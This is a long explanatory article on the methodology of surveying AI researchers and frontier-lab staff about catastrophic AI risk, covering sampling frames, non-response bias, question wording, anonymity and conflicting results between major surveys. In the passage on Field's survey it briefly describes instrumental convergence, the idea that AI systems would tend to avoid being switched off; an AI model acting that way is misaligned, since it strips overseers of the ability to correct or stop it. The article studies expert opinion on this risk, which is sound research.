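# Surveying AI researchers and lab staff about catastrophic risk: sampling, social pressure and anonymity

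## What does a survey of AI researchers on catastrophic risk measure, and where can it go wrong?

A survey on catastrophic AI risk asks people who study or build AI how likely it is to cause human extinction or comparable harm. These surveys get a lot of attention. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run one series since 2016. The first paper from that series was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to the group's *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Most readers see the result as a single line, such as "AI researchers put the chance at 5 per cent".

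The people whose opinions matter most are hard to reach. They work at frontier labs, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that train the most capable general AI models. They work with new systems before outsiders can. They also know one another, and a candid answer may cause them trouble at work. How far a published percentage reflects their private beliefs depends on who received the question, who replied, how they read it and what they were willing to write down.

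### Who counts as an AI researcher

"AI researchers" can mean people who publish papers on AI, employees of frontier labs, or people who work on AI safety. The groups overlap (a safety researcher at Anthropic with a recent conference paper belongs to all three), but they differ a lot in size, and there is no reason to expect them to hold the same views.

Published researchers are the largest group and the easiest to list, because their names are on their papers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) listed everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five leading conferences or in one leading journal, about 21,800 people. A looser definition gives a longer list. By AI Impacts' account, a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had 53 per cent more respondents and a response rate of 4 per cent, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations.

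The only figures for lab staff are company headcounts. Anthropic had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market filing. OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to grow to about 8,000, according to Fortune (2026), which cites a Financial Times story based on two unnamed sources. Both totals include everyone on the payroll, such as sales staff, so the number of researchers is smaller and can't be worked out from them.

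Estimates of the safety group's size are close to guesswork. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people at AI companies who focus on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. This is a columnist's rough figure and leaves out universities, charities and government institutes. Safety researchers are a small part of the big surveys. AI Impacts reasons that nearly all of them would say they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents in 2023 chose that answer.

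### What the respondent supplies

Respondents usually give a probability. In one question, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or cause a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Journalists and people in the field call such a probability p(doom).

Other questions in the same survey asked 1,345 people to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to engineered viruses, deserved over the next thirty years. The survey team then used the ratings to rank the scenarios. These ratings are hard to convert into probabilities. The survey team acknowledges that a respondent might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or both. For example, someone who sees a 1 per cent chance of extinction could reasonably call it an extreme concern.

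Finally, respondents can describe their worries in their own words, in a comment box or an interview. These answers take longer to analyse and give no headline number, but they can include details that a percentage leaves out. Some people who filled in comment boxes for AI Impacts had outcomes other than extinction in mind.

Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 20 per cent chance of rain on a hundred days can count how many were wet. But advanced AI can arrive only once, and humanity's survival would fit a risk estimate of 5 per cent about as well as one of 20 per cent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted in September 2026 that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, but says that anyone who gives such a number is "just making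 a wild guess".

So we can't check whether the forecast is accurate, but we can study whether the published figure matches what the respondents believe. Their beliefs are still worth knowing. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and AI Impacts points out that a survey can refute that claim even if every forecast in it is poor.

### One answer, from belief to headline

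Survey methodologists use a standard framework, called total survey error, to classify the ways a survey result can be wrong. The textbook account in Bit by Bit's *Total survey error* divides the problems into representation (who you talk to) and measurement (what you learn from them), and warns that doing one well cannot make up for doing the other badly. Statistical agencies use finer categories. According to *Chinks in the armor*, Statistics Sweden grades its products separately on several kinds of error, including errors in the list of people, in who responds, in measurement and in data processing.

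Nora, an invented respondent, trains models at a frontier lab and privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent. Unlike Nora, real respondents may come up with a number only when asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly six orders of magnitude apart, depending on how the researchers asked.

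A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which a survey team draws the people it invites. If the team invites only people who have recently published papers, and Nora has published nothing since she joined the lab, her 20 per cent never enters the data. Leaving out people like her is called coverage error. People with papers can be missed too. Grace and colleagues started with about 21,800 names and ended with 18,459 working email addresses, so they lost about 15 per cent of the list before anyone had decided whether to reply. A list of lab staff can also be out of date. On the headcounts above, at least four in five of Anthropic's current employees joined after the end of 2024, so a list from that year would miss them.

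**The decision to respond.** Even if the invitation reaches Nora, she may not reply, because she is busy or wonders who will see her answer. In the 2023 survey, 15 per cent of those with working addresses took part. A low response rate biases the results only when people's decision to reply is related to their opinion, which is called non-response bias. If people who put the risk at 20 per cent ignore the email as often as people who put it at 5 per cent, the average will still be about right.

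**Respondents can misread the question.** Suppose Nora's 20 per cent consists of 12 points for extinction and 8 for people surviving but permanently losing control. The phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" should make the question cover both, but she skims it, sees "extinction" and answers 12. Mistakes like hers are easy to make because people in the field already use "doom" to mean different things. Axios lists literal extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society. Survey teams can catch some of these mistakes in advance. AI Impacts had test respondents say aloud what they thought each question meant as they took the survey.

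Nora now has 12 in mind, but she still has to decide what to say. If she expects the interviewer or her colleagues to find 12 alarmist, she may say "five, maybe ten". Survey researchers call this social desirability bias, the shift in an answer towards what the respondent thinks others approve of. In a team where everyone worries about AI, the same pressure could push her number up.

Errors can arise when answers are recorded. An interviewer may hear "five, maybe ten" and type 5. Web forms avoid that error but introduce others. Grace and colleagues had to clean the raw answers before analysing them. They changed "10%" to 10, converted calendar years such as 2033 into a number of years from 2023, and removed answers in which the probability of an event having happened fell over time, a mistake that 196 people made. These rules are sensible, but the team also changed "<20" to 20, and someone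 who types "<20" may well believe the figure is 3.

The choice of how to summarise the answers can affect a survey's published result more than any earlier step. For the question about future AI advances, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. A journalist could truthfully report either number, and will probably also shorten the question to "extinction". AI Impacts warns that this simplification can mislead, since it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents place on literal extinction.

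Nora's 20 has now become a 5, which can't be distinguished from the 5 of a colleague who believes that figure. These errors also need different remedies, since a better list of people to survey would not have corrected her misreading, nor would a clearer question have eased her nerves.

### Random error and bias

Chance affected both Nora's selection and her answer. She might have said ten on another morning, or another draw of names might have picked the person at the next desk instead. Random errors like these push some answers up and others down, so they tend to cancel out as the number of respondents grows.

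A survey's average depends partly on who is sampled. *Total Survey Error framework*, a set of course notes, gives the example of drawing eight employees from a list of ten. There are 45 ways to do that, and each would give a slightly different average. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, roughly the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the number of respondents. Answers to the extinction question have a standard deviation of 23 percentage points in the data of Grace and colleagues, so with 1,321 respondents the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 points. With 30 respondents and the same spread, it would be about 4.2 points.

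Bias shifts a survey's results in one direction, and adding respondents doesn't remove it. In a hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, 50 put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and 50 put it at 5 per cent, so the true average is 12.5 per cent. If the more worried researchers are warier of surveys, perhaps only 10 of them reply, compared with 20 of the others. The average of the replies is then 10 per cent and the median is 5 per cent. With ten times as many researchers and the same response rates, the survey would have 300 respondents instead of 30 and would look more precise, but the average and median would be the same.

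For an average, the two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The variance here is the square of the standard error. If the bias is 5 points (an invented figure) and the spread is as above, the typical error with 30 respondents is the square root of 25 + 17.6, or about 6.5 points. With 1,321 respondents it is the square root of 25 + 0.4, or about 5.0 points, so having 44 times as many respondents reduces the typical error by about 1.5 points.

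The same stage of a survey can introduce both random error and bias. Smith's *Total Survey Error* lists one set of error sources, including refusals, wording, interviewers and data entry, under both variance and bias. For example, an interviewer who mishears answers at random adds noise, but if the same interviewer always writes down the lower of two numbers, the results are biased. Readers couldn't detect that bias from the published average.

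### Why lab staff are a hard case

A team surveying the safety researchers at one company may have only a few dozen people to ask, so sampling error stays large unless nearly all of them take part. If everyone takes part, the survey is a census and has no sampling error, but the results will still be biased if people shade their answers.

There is no public list of AI lab staff, so a survey team can't compute a response rate or compare those who answered with those who did not. This makes non-response bias very hard to estimate. A team surveying published authors can at least report whom it invited and what share replied.

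Lab employees also have their careers at stake, including money they have not yet received. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's outstanding stock options had a paper value of $98.2 billion at the end of June 2026, and that holders could exercise only about half of that at the time. An academic who says in a survey that AI may kill everyone risks some teasing, but a lab employee may worry about her employer, and she can reasonably ask who could link her to her answer.

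Survey teams can promise anonymity or confidentiality, and people often confuse the two. In an anonymous survey, not even the researchers can link an answer to a person, whereas in a confidential one they could make the link but promise not to reveal it. Grace and colleagues told recipients that they would anonymise the results, but they sent the survey by private link to individual addresses and paid respondents. According to AI Impacts, the team also looked up demographic details of people who had not replied, which it could do only if it knew who they were. By these definitions, the survey was closer to confidential than anonymous. The difference hardly matters to a professor, but in a confidential survey Nora has to rely on strangers to keep a file safe. Even an anonymous survey could expose her if it included questions about her employer, team and years of service, since those details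 together might fit only one person.

Full anonymity also has drawbacks for the researchers. If nobody can tell who has replied, Nora may write 20, but the researchers can't compare the people who replied with those who didn't, or be sure that nobody replied more than once. This illustrates the point in *Total survey error in practice* that efforts to reduce one type of error can increase another.

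## What have the large surveys found, and why do they disagree?

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The typical respondent put the chance of extinction, or something about as bad, at roughly 5 per cent in the first three rounds and 10 per cent in the latest. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their worries, and only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site.

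Most of this disagreement comes from the questions, which differed enough that a researcher could answer both surveys honestly and be counted as alarmed in one and calm in the other. It's much harder to say whether either survey's results hold for the researchers who didn't reply, who far outnumbered those who did in both surveys.

### Four rounds of one survey

AI Impacts builds its sampling frame from lists of authors. In 2016 it invited people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. In 2022 it invited a random half of the people who had published at either conference the year before. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and in December 2024 it invited people from a new list of authors at the same six venues. It did not publish those results until September 2026.

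| Fielded | Replies | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% or 10%, depending on the question |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 10% |

The response rate has fallen with each round. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round the team sent 19,874 invitations and had to discard 472 of the 2,052 replies, nearly a quarter, because they came from people it had invited by mistake. That left the number in the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Sampling frames can include ineligible people, although discussions of them usually focus on who is missing.

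The 2023 round is the best documented. Grace and colleagues sent an announcement, then an invitation, then at least four reminders, all within three weeks. Their emails gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong feelings about extinction would have no special reason to open the survey or delete the email. This can only have worked in part, because the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the team, so recipients could find out more about the topic. By 2023, plenty of researchers had also read about the survey or taken it before.

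The team also paid respondents. In a pilot, it offered $50 to 5 per cent of the list and nothing to another 5 per cent. The paid group replied so much more often that the team extended the offer to everyone. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the pay was close to $190 an hour. That rate should attract some people who have no interest in the topic, which is very important for a survey like this one.

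### What the wording does

The 2016 survey included only one question that mentioned extinction. Respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5 per cent for the worst outcome and 20 per cent for the best.

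From 2022 the team also asked about extinction directly. It used two versions of this question that year and three the next, and gave each respondent one at random in addition to the older question about five outcomes. Every version grouped extinction with permanent and severe disempowerment.

| What respondents estimated | 2022 mean | 2022 median | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
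| Future AI advances cause it | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 14% | 5% | 9.0% | 5% |

The second question covers a narrower set of events than the first, because losing control of an advanced AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Its answers should therefore be no higher, but they were higher in both years. The gap in 2023 was 3.2 points with a standard error of about 1.2, so chance is an unlikely explanation. As a group, the respondents rated a part as more likely than the whole, which people often do when a question supplies a vivid mechanism. No individual contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two versions.

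The fourth row is even stranger. Its mean was 9 per cent, well below the means for all three direct questions, and this time the same people answered both kinds of question. Yet "extremely bad" is at least as wide a category as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that the machines exist should, if anything, raise the estimate. The format may explain the gap, because someone spreading 100 points over five boxes has to take points for extinction away from another outcome, while a direct question about extinction requires no such trade-off.

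The two kinds of question can also show different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The mean for the plain extinction question rose by half a percentage point. In January 2024, a writer could have cited a correct figure to report either that AI researchers had become less worried or that their views hadn't changed.

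Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* begins with the headlines about the survey, nearly all of which announced a 5 per cent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected to how the survey team framed its questions. He thought that many came from the standpoint of people who already worry about existential risk, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts.

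He is right about the wording of the five-outcome question. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could not say so there and had to accept the premise or leave the survey, because it was the only question that respondents could not skip. The objection applies less to the direct questions, which mention "future AI advances" without assuming how far those advances will go, so a sceptic could enter 0.

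AI Impacts replies to its critics that everyone who completed the survey was asked about the issue in two ways, and that across all respondents the survey used four precisely worded questions. The median answer was 5 per cent on three of them and 10 per cent on the other. AI Impacts concludes that the finding does not depend on one phrase. That seems correct as far as it goes, because if the assumption about machine intelligence were inflating the answers, the questions without it should have produced lower medians, but they produced the same or higher ones.

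But all four questions mention extinction and ask for a percentage. Respondents who had never thought about the matter still had to give a number, and 5% is a comfortable answer for someone who worries that 0 would seem arrogant and 50 extreme. Similar answers to the four questions therefore can't show what the same people would have written if they had first seen the odds of other rare disasters. In the Karger experiment, seeing those odds first greatly lowered college graduates' estimates. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' training may protect them from an effect that large, and they note that people who had thought more about the subject tended to give higher numbers. Their guess about training is reasonable, but nobody has run the experiment on AI researchers.

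### Did the risk estimate double?

In the December 2024 round, the median answer to the general question about future AI advances rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean rose from 16.2 to 18.3. Portfolio also gives a mean of 18.2 per cent for the 1,489 answers to all three direct versions combined, with 51 per cent of respondents giving at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent giving at least 25. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, has the same headline numbers.

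The mean rose much less than the median, so opinion across the field may have changed less than the doubled median suggests. Pooling the three versions from 2023 in the same way gives a mean of about 16.6 per cent, so the increase was less than 2 points.

The median jumped because people almost always answer in round numbers such as 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent. The median stays at one of those values until enough answers change, then jumps to the next. In 2023, just over half of respondents gave 10 per cent or more on the question about losing control, and the median was 10. On the other two direct questions, somewhat under half did, and the median was 5. In 2024, the pooled share giving 10 per cent or more was 51 per cent. If a small fraction of respondents had written 5 instead of 10, the median would have been 5 per cent, the same as in 2016.

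So opinion probably shifted modestly. The rise in the pooled mean is around twice its standard error if the answers were as spread out in 2024 as in 2023. Part of the rise could come from a change in who replied, since the response rate dropped by a third between the two rounds. The results came out 21 months after the respondents answered in December 2024. Reports in the autumn of 2026 presented the numbers next to that summer's news, which had not yet happened when the respondents answered.

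### Why 3 per cent and 51 per cent can both be true

The London survey asked respondents an open question about what worried them, and 3 per cent put existential risk first. This appears to contradict the AI Impacts survey, in which 51 per cent gave that risk a probability of 10 per cent or more.

Nora, the invented lab researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, shows why the two results needn't conflict. Asked for her greatest worry about AI, she might well say fake videos, because she is certain about them, they are doing harm this year, and her mother has already fallen for one. AI Impacts would correctly count her among the more worried half of the field, and the London team would also be correct to count her among the 97 per cent who put something other than catastrophe first.

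A respondent can name only one top worry, but the probability they give to extinction doesn't depend on what else worries them. In principle, every researcher in the London survey could have put extinction at 10 per cent without any of them naming it as their top worry. Conversely, someone who thinks extinction has a 1 per cent chance may still name it first because the stakes are so high. That person would add to London's 3 per cent while pulling AI Impacts' average down.

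AI Impacts' own data show the same pattern. In its 2024 round, it again asked respondents to rate future scenarios. According to Portfolio, 83 per cent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Dangerous groups with engineered viruses or other powerful tools, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality each drew that rating from around 70 per cent, and a powerful AI with badly set goals drew it from 46 per cent. If AI Impacts had made those respondents pick one concern, existential risk would very likely have ranked far down the list, even though the survey is famous for finding that researchers fear extinction.

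The open format also makes low counts hard to interpret. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and recent news comes to mind easily, so a low count may mean that respondents reject an idea or simply that they weren't thinking about it. A closed question with a box marked "probability of human extinction" suggests to respondents that sensible people have a number to put there. The open question will therefore tend to undercount people who take the risk seriously and the closed one will tend to overcount them, but neither survey can show by how much. A team could find out by asking the same people both questions in random order.

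People still draw large conclusions from these surveys. The 3 per cent figure is weak support for the London team's argument that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. That may be good advice, but the respondents were choosing a main worry, and nobody had asked them whether the others deserved attention. The AI Impacts figures are just as easy to misuse, because a high risk estimate evidently doesn't mean that the field favours slowing down. In 2024, 34 per cent of the survey's respondents said that faster AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34 per cent said slower progress would.

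AI Impacts has criticised the London survey for its response rate, which it puts at 4 per cent. AI Impacts is a rival whose own surveys have all been smaller, and people quote the London result against its findings. The criticism still holds, because when only one person in 25 responds, we can know almost nothing for certain about the other 24.

Yet non-response is a poor explanation for the gap between 3 and 51 per cent, which comes mostly from the difference in the questions asked. If 51 per cent of all the researchers invited to the London survey would have named existential risk first, and the survey found 3 per cent only because such people didn't reply, they would have to have been about 34 times less likely to reply than everyone else. Nothing known about survey response suggests a difference close to that size.

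### Smaller surveys and other outcomes

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in 2019, again starting from a list of conference authors. They heard from 524 people, about 17 per cent of those they contacted. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of respondents thought AI safety deserved more priority than it was getting. The figure was 47 per cent in the 2016 AI Impacts survey and 70 per cent in 2023. In 2024, 72 per cent wanted more safety research.

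This is the most consistent result in the literature, but also one of the least informative about catastrophe. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions", which few engineers would probably oppose. AI Impacts used a definition closer to its own interests, with "long-term existential risks" among the examples, and got nearly the same percentage. In 2023, Grace and colleagues added research on bias to the examples for some respondents, and it made no detectable difference. People seem to respond to the general idea that safety is good, however the survey defines it.

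Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed only 111 AI experts, but Field asked what they knew as well as what they thought. While 78 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This could be because the arguments persuade people who study them, or because people who find the arguments persuasive go on to study them, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

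The size of the catastrophe matters as much as the form of the question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered in several rounds and could revise their answers between rounds. Under business as usual, they gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. AI Impacts' 10 per cent covers all time, but its threshold for catastrophe is much higher. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a single very bad hurricane can cost that much. At that threshold, environmental harm and unemployment both count as catastrophic risks. A reader who sees only "experts give AI catastrophe a 10 per cent chance" can't tell which survey the figure came from, even though the events in question differ in scale by a factor of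 thousands.

The newest survey is one of the smallest. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, including unreviewed preprints. About 30 per cent found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Sampling error alone is about 9 percentage points either way for each figure. "Plausible" is also a weak word, since a respondent who puts the chance at 2 per cent could honestly choose "somewhat plausible".

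### How much could the silent majority change?

In the 2023 round, 85 per cent of the people with working email addresses did not reply. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something as bad. Without assumptions about what the non-respondents think, the share among everyone invited could be almost anything.

The respondents who hold the view are 40 per cent of the 15 per cent who responded, or 6 per cent of everyone invited. The true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6 per cent, if no non-respondent shares the view, to 91 per cent (6 plus 85), if they all do. For the 2024 round, with 51 per cent of respondents and a 10 per cent response rate, the range is 5 to 95 per cent.

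Both extremes are implausible, so it is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ to change the conclusion. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the 40 per cent would fall to about 20.

The exact formula is short. If *s* is the share of respondents who hold a view, and people who hold it are *r* times as likely to reply as people who don't, then

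true share = s / (s + r(1 − s))

With *s* at 40 per cent, this gives:

| How likely worried researchers were to reply, compared with the others | True share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Three times as likely | 18% |
| Twice as likely | 25% |
| Equally likely | 40% |
| Half as likely | 57% |
| A third as likely | 67% |

If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, about 33 per cent of them and 11 per cent of the others would have replied. That would be a big difference, given that the email didn't mention extinction. Even then, nearly a fifth of the field would put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Non-response bias could plausibly undermine the claim that half of AI researchers take this risk seriously, but not the claim that a substantial minority do.

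Critics rarely mention the bottom rows of the table, but they deserve as much attention as the top ones. People worried about catastrophic risk might be keener to answer surveys, but they might also be more senior or busier, or work at companies that discourage taking part, which would make them less likely to respond.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows what happens when the topic does attract people. At the start of an event at Harvard University, a research team gave the audience a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The mean answer was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI authors. The Harvard team had also added a phrase about progress being "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. But people had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, and that almost certainly raised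 the average a great deal. A survey invitation that advertised a question about human extinction would have recruited AI researchers in much the same way.

### What the checks can and can't catch

As one check for non-response bias, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. They compared gender, region, citations, the year people began their doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or academia. People in industry were 61 per cent as likely to reply as the average invitee, women 66 per cent, people with at least 1,000 citations 69 per cent, and people in Asia 84 per cent.

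These groups mostly held similar views. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent among respondents in both industry and academia, so weighting the results to account for the missing industry researchers would not change the median.

This is reassuring about industry researchers in general if those who replied resemble those who didn't. The check can't establish that, because it compares groups and the bias may be within each group. Suppose 25 per cent of researchers in both industry and academia worry about extinction, and they reply at twice the rate of those who don't. The two groups would have identical medians, reweighting would change nothing, and the published share would still be 40 per cent. Reweighting by opinion isn't possible either, because a public web page can supply a non-respondent's citation count but not their opinion. The low response from industry also matters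 because the frontier labs are there, and few of their staff were on the list to begin with.

The team also checked for bias question by question. On average, 96 per cent of the people who saw a question answered it, and even the most skipped question was answered by 90 per cent. Respondents were therefore not avoiding the awkward questions once they had started. This check tells us nothing about the 85 per cent who did not open the survey.

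Their third argument is that if enthusiasts had been heavily overrepresented, the group claiming "a great deal" of thought about smarter-than-human machines should have been much larger than 10.3 per cent. This is the strongest of the checks. Even if every one of those people gave extinction a 10 per cent chance or more, and none of them belonged in the sample, removing them all would lower the share giving that answer only from 40 per cent to 33, so their presence can't explain the result.

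A milder form of selection could still have skewed the results. People who have thought "a lot" about the subject, or who merely find it interesting, may be a bit more likely to take the survey and a bit more worried, and there are many more of them than true enthusiasts. On the extinction questions, respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject had a median of 9 per cent, compared with 5 for those who had thought little. The preprint isn't a reliable guide to how strong this link is, because two of its tables seem to contradict each other. In one, 71 per cent of the group that had thought more about the subject gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, which would put the group's median above 10 per cent. The other gives what appears to be the same group a median of 5 per cent for those outcomes.

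Survey teams also often compare early answers with late ones. They assume that people who reply only after several reminders resemble non-respondents, so if early and late respondents hold similar views, non-respondents probably do too. The check is easy and worth making, but it would have little power here because most people received their invitation on 15 October 2023 and the survey closed on the 24th. A "late" respondent took only about a week to reply, and there is no particular reason to expect that person to think like someone who would never answer any survey, or like someone who deleted this one because they recognised the senders and disliked their work.

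These checks all rely on people who replied, or on facts about non-respondents that are unrelated to their opinions. The only direct remedy is to get answers from some of the people who would otherwise not have replied. In the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the commenter Christiano was answering proposed that, instead of writing to everybody, the team could pick perhaps 4,000 researchers at random and offer each of them something like $100.

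Paying more to fewer people looks worthwhile. If everyone who replied in 2023 took the $50, the rewards cost about $139,000, enough to pay $100 each to roughly 1,390 people, or 35 per cent of a sample of 4,000. The sampling error on a 40 per cent share would grow from 0.9 points to 1.3, which hardly matters, while the range of possible true values would shrink from 6–91 per cent to 14–79. That is still wide, but a strong selection effect would be harder to believe. For worried researchers to have been three times as likely to reply as the rest, about 77 per cent of them would have to have replied, against about 26 per cent of the rest. At the 2023 response rate, the equivalent figures are 33 and 11 per cent.

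Nobody knows whether offering $100 would get 35 per cent of AI researchers to respond, since some earn so much that it may be little incentive. AI Impacts again used a long contact list for its 2024 round, emailing almost 20,000 addresses and getting no reply from nine in ten.

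## How can lab staff be sampled when there is no list of them?

The list of authors that AI Impacts emailed in December 2024 included few staff from the frontier labs, so the survey would have revealed little about those labs even if everyone had replied. Surveying lab staff requires finding them some other way, and every method misses some people and oversamples others.

### What author lists leave out

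*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected papers on generative AI that five companies and six American universities released between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided each paper among institutions by their share of its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On that measure, OpenAI had 64 papers, Anthropic 62, Google DeepMind 969, and the six universities 3,578 combined.

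These figures count papers, not people, but they give a fair idea of what an author list would contain. Google DeepMind produced 88 per cent of the three labs' papers, so a survey that drew lab researchers from author lists would mostly reach Google DeepMind staff. The totals for OpenAI and Anthropic would be lower if the team had not included research blog posts from both companies' websites. It searched those websites because OpenAlex, the open database that supplied the other papers, had nothing from Anthropic.

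Some lab researchers appear on author lists because of papers they wrote as students. But their university email addresses may no longer work, and a survey team that relies on the affiliation printed on the paper will count them as academics.

Choosing experts by hand doesn't necessarily bring in more lab staff. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, picked 76 experts for their influential publications, leadership roles and involvement in major conferences. Only six of them (7.9 per cent) came from industry, a category that covers far more than the frontier labs. The team lists this as a limitation.

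How much such a gap matters depends on the size of the missing group and on how different its views are:

coverage bias = share left out × (average of those on the list − average of those left out)

Suppose lab staff are a tenth of the field and put the chance of catastrophe at 35 per cent on average, while everyone else puts it at 15. The field's true average is then 17 per cent, and a survey that leaves out the labs will be 2 points too low (0.1 × (15 − 35) = −2). That error hardly matters for a statement about the whole field, since changes in wording moved the AI Impacts averages by more. But 15 per cent is 20 points too low as an estimate for lab staff, and no one could detect that error from the survey data.

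A survey that samples from a list of only some lab staff can still give a badly wrong estimate. If the fifth of a lab's researchers who publish put the risk of catastrophe at 15 per cent on average, and the other four-fifths put it at 25 per cent, the average for the whole lab is 23 per cent. A survey of only those who publish will be 8 points too low, even if all of them reply.

Nobody knows how much lab staff differ from the rest of the field. Among the published authors in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, people in industry and academia had the same median. There seemed to be a gap on a related subject when Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Asked what happens once AI systems can do AI research, the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers were. Only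 seven of the 25 worked at a frontier lab at the time, and four more had left one, so this is only weak evidence that lab staff may differ from the rest of the field, and it doesn't show by how much.

### Building a list from profiles

A survey team can make its own list by searching LinkedIn for people who name a lab as their employer. *We are not Future-ready* (2025), an interview study about privacy with AI developers in Europe, used a similar method. The researchers searched for job titles such as "ML Engineer" and approached more than 150 people with suitable profiles. They exchanged emails with 45 and interviewed 17, or about one in nine of those approached. I don't expect a survey of lab staff on catastrophic risk to recruit a larger share, because few of those developers are likely to have worked at a frontier lab, and privacy is a less sensitive topic than whether your employer could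 cause a catastrophe.

Profiles also go out of date. Some people leave a lab without updating theirs, so the list includes former staff, and it misses people who joined recently or have no profile. People looking for a new job tend to keep their profiles full and current, so the list probably overrepresents those who are thinking of leaving. Job titles are little help in identifying researchers, since OpenAI and Anthropic both call a wide range of engineers and scientists "member of technical staff".

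The team would also struggle to tell how complete its list was. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, notes that staff counts for OpenAI and Anthropic are published sporadically and are hard to verify. Commercial workforce data can be worse. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives a headcount of 464 for December 2025, about a tenth of the roughly 4,500 that Fortune reported for March 2026. The smaller number may cover only one of OpenAI's legal entities, but the same page also gives an average salary of $75,500, which is hard to believe however OpenAI is defined.

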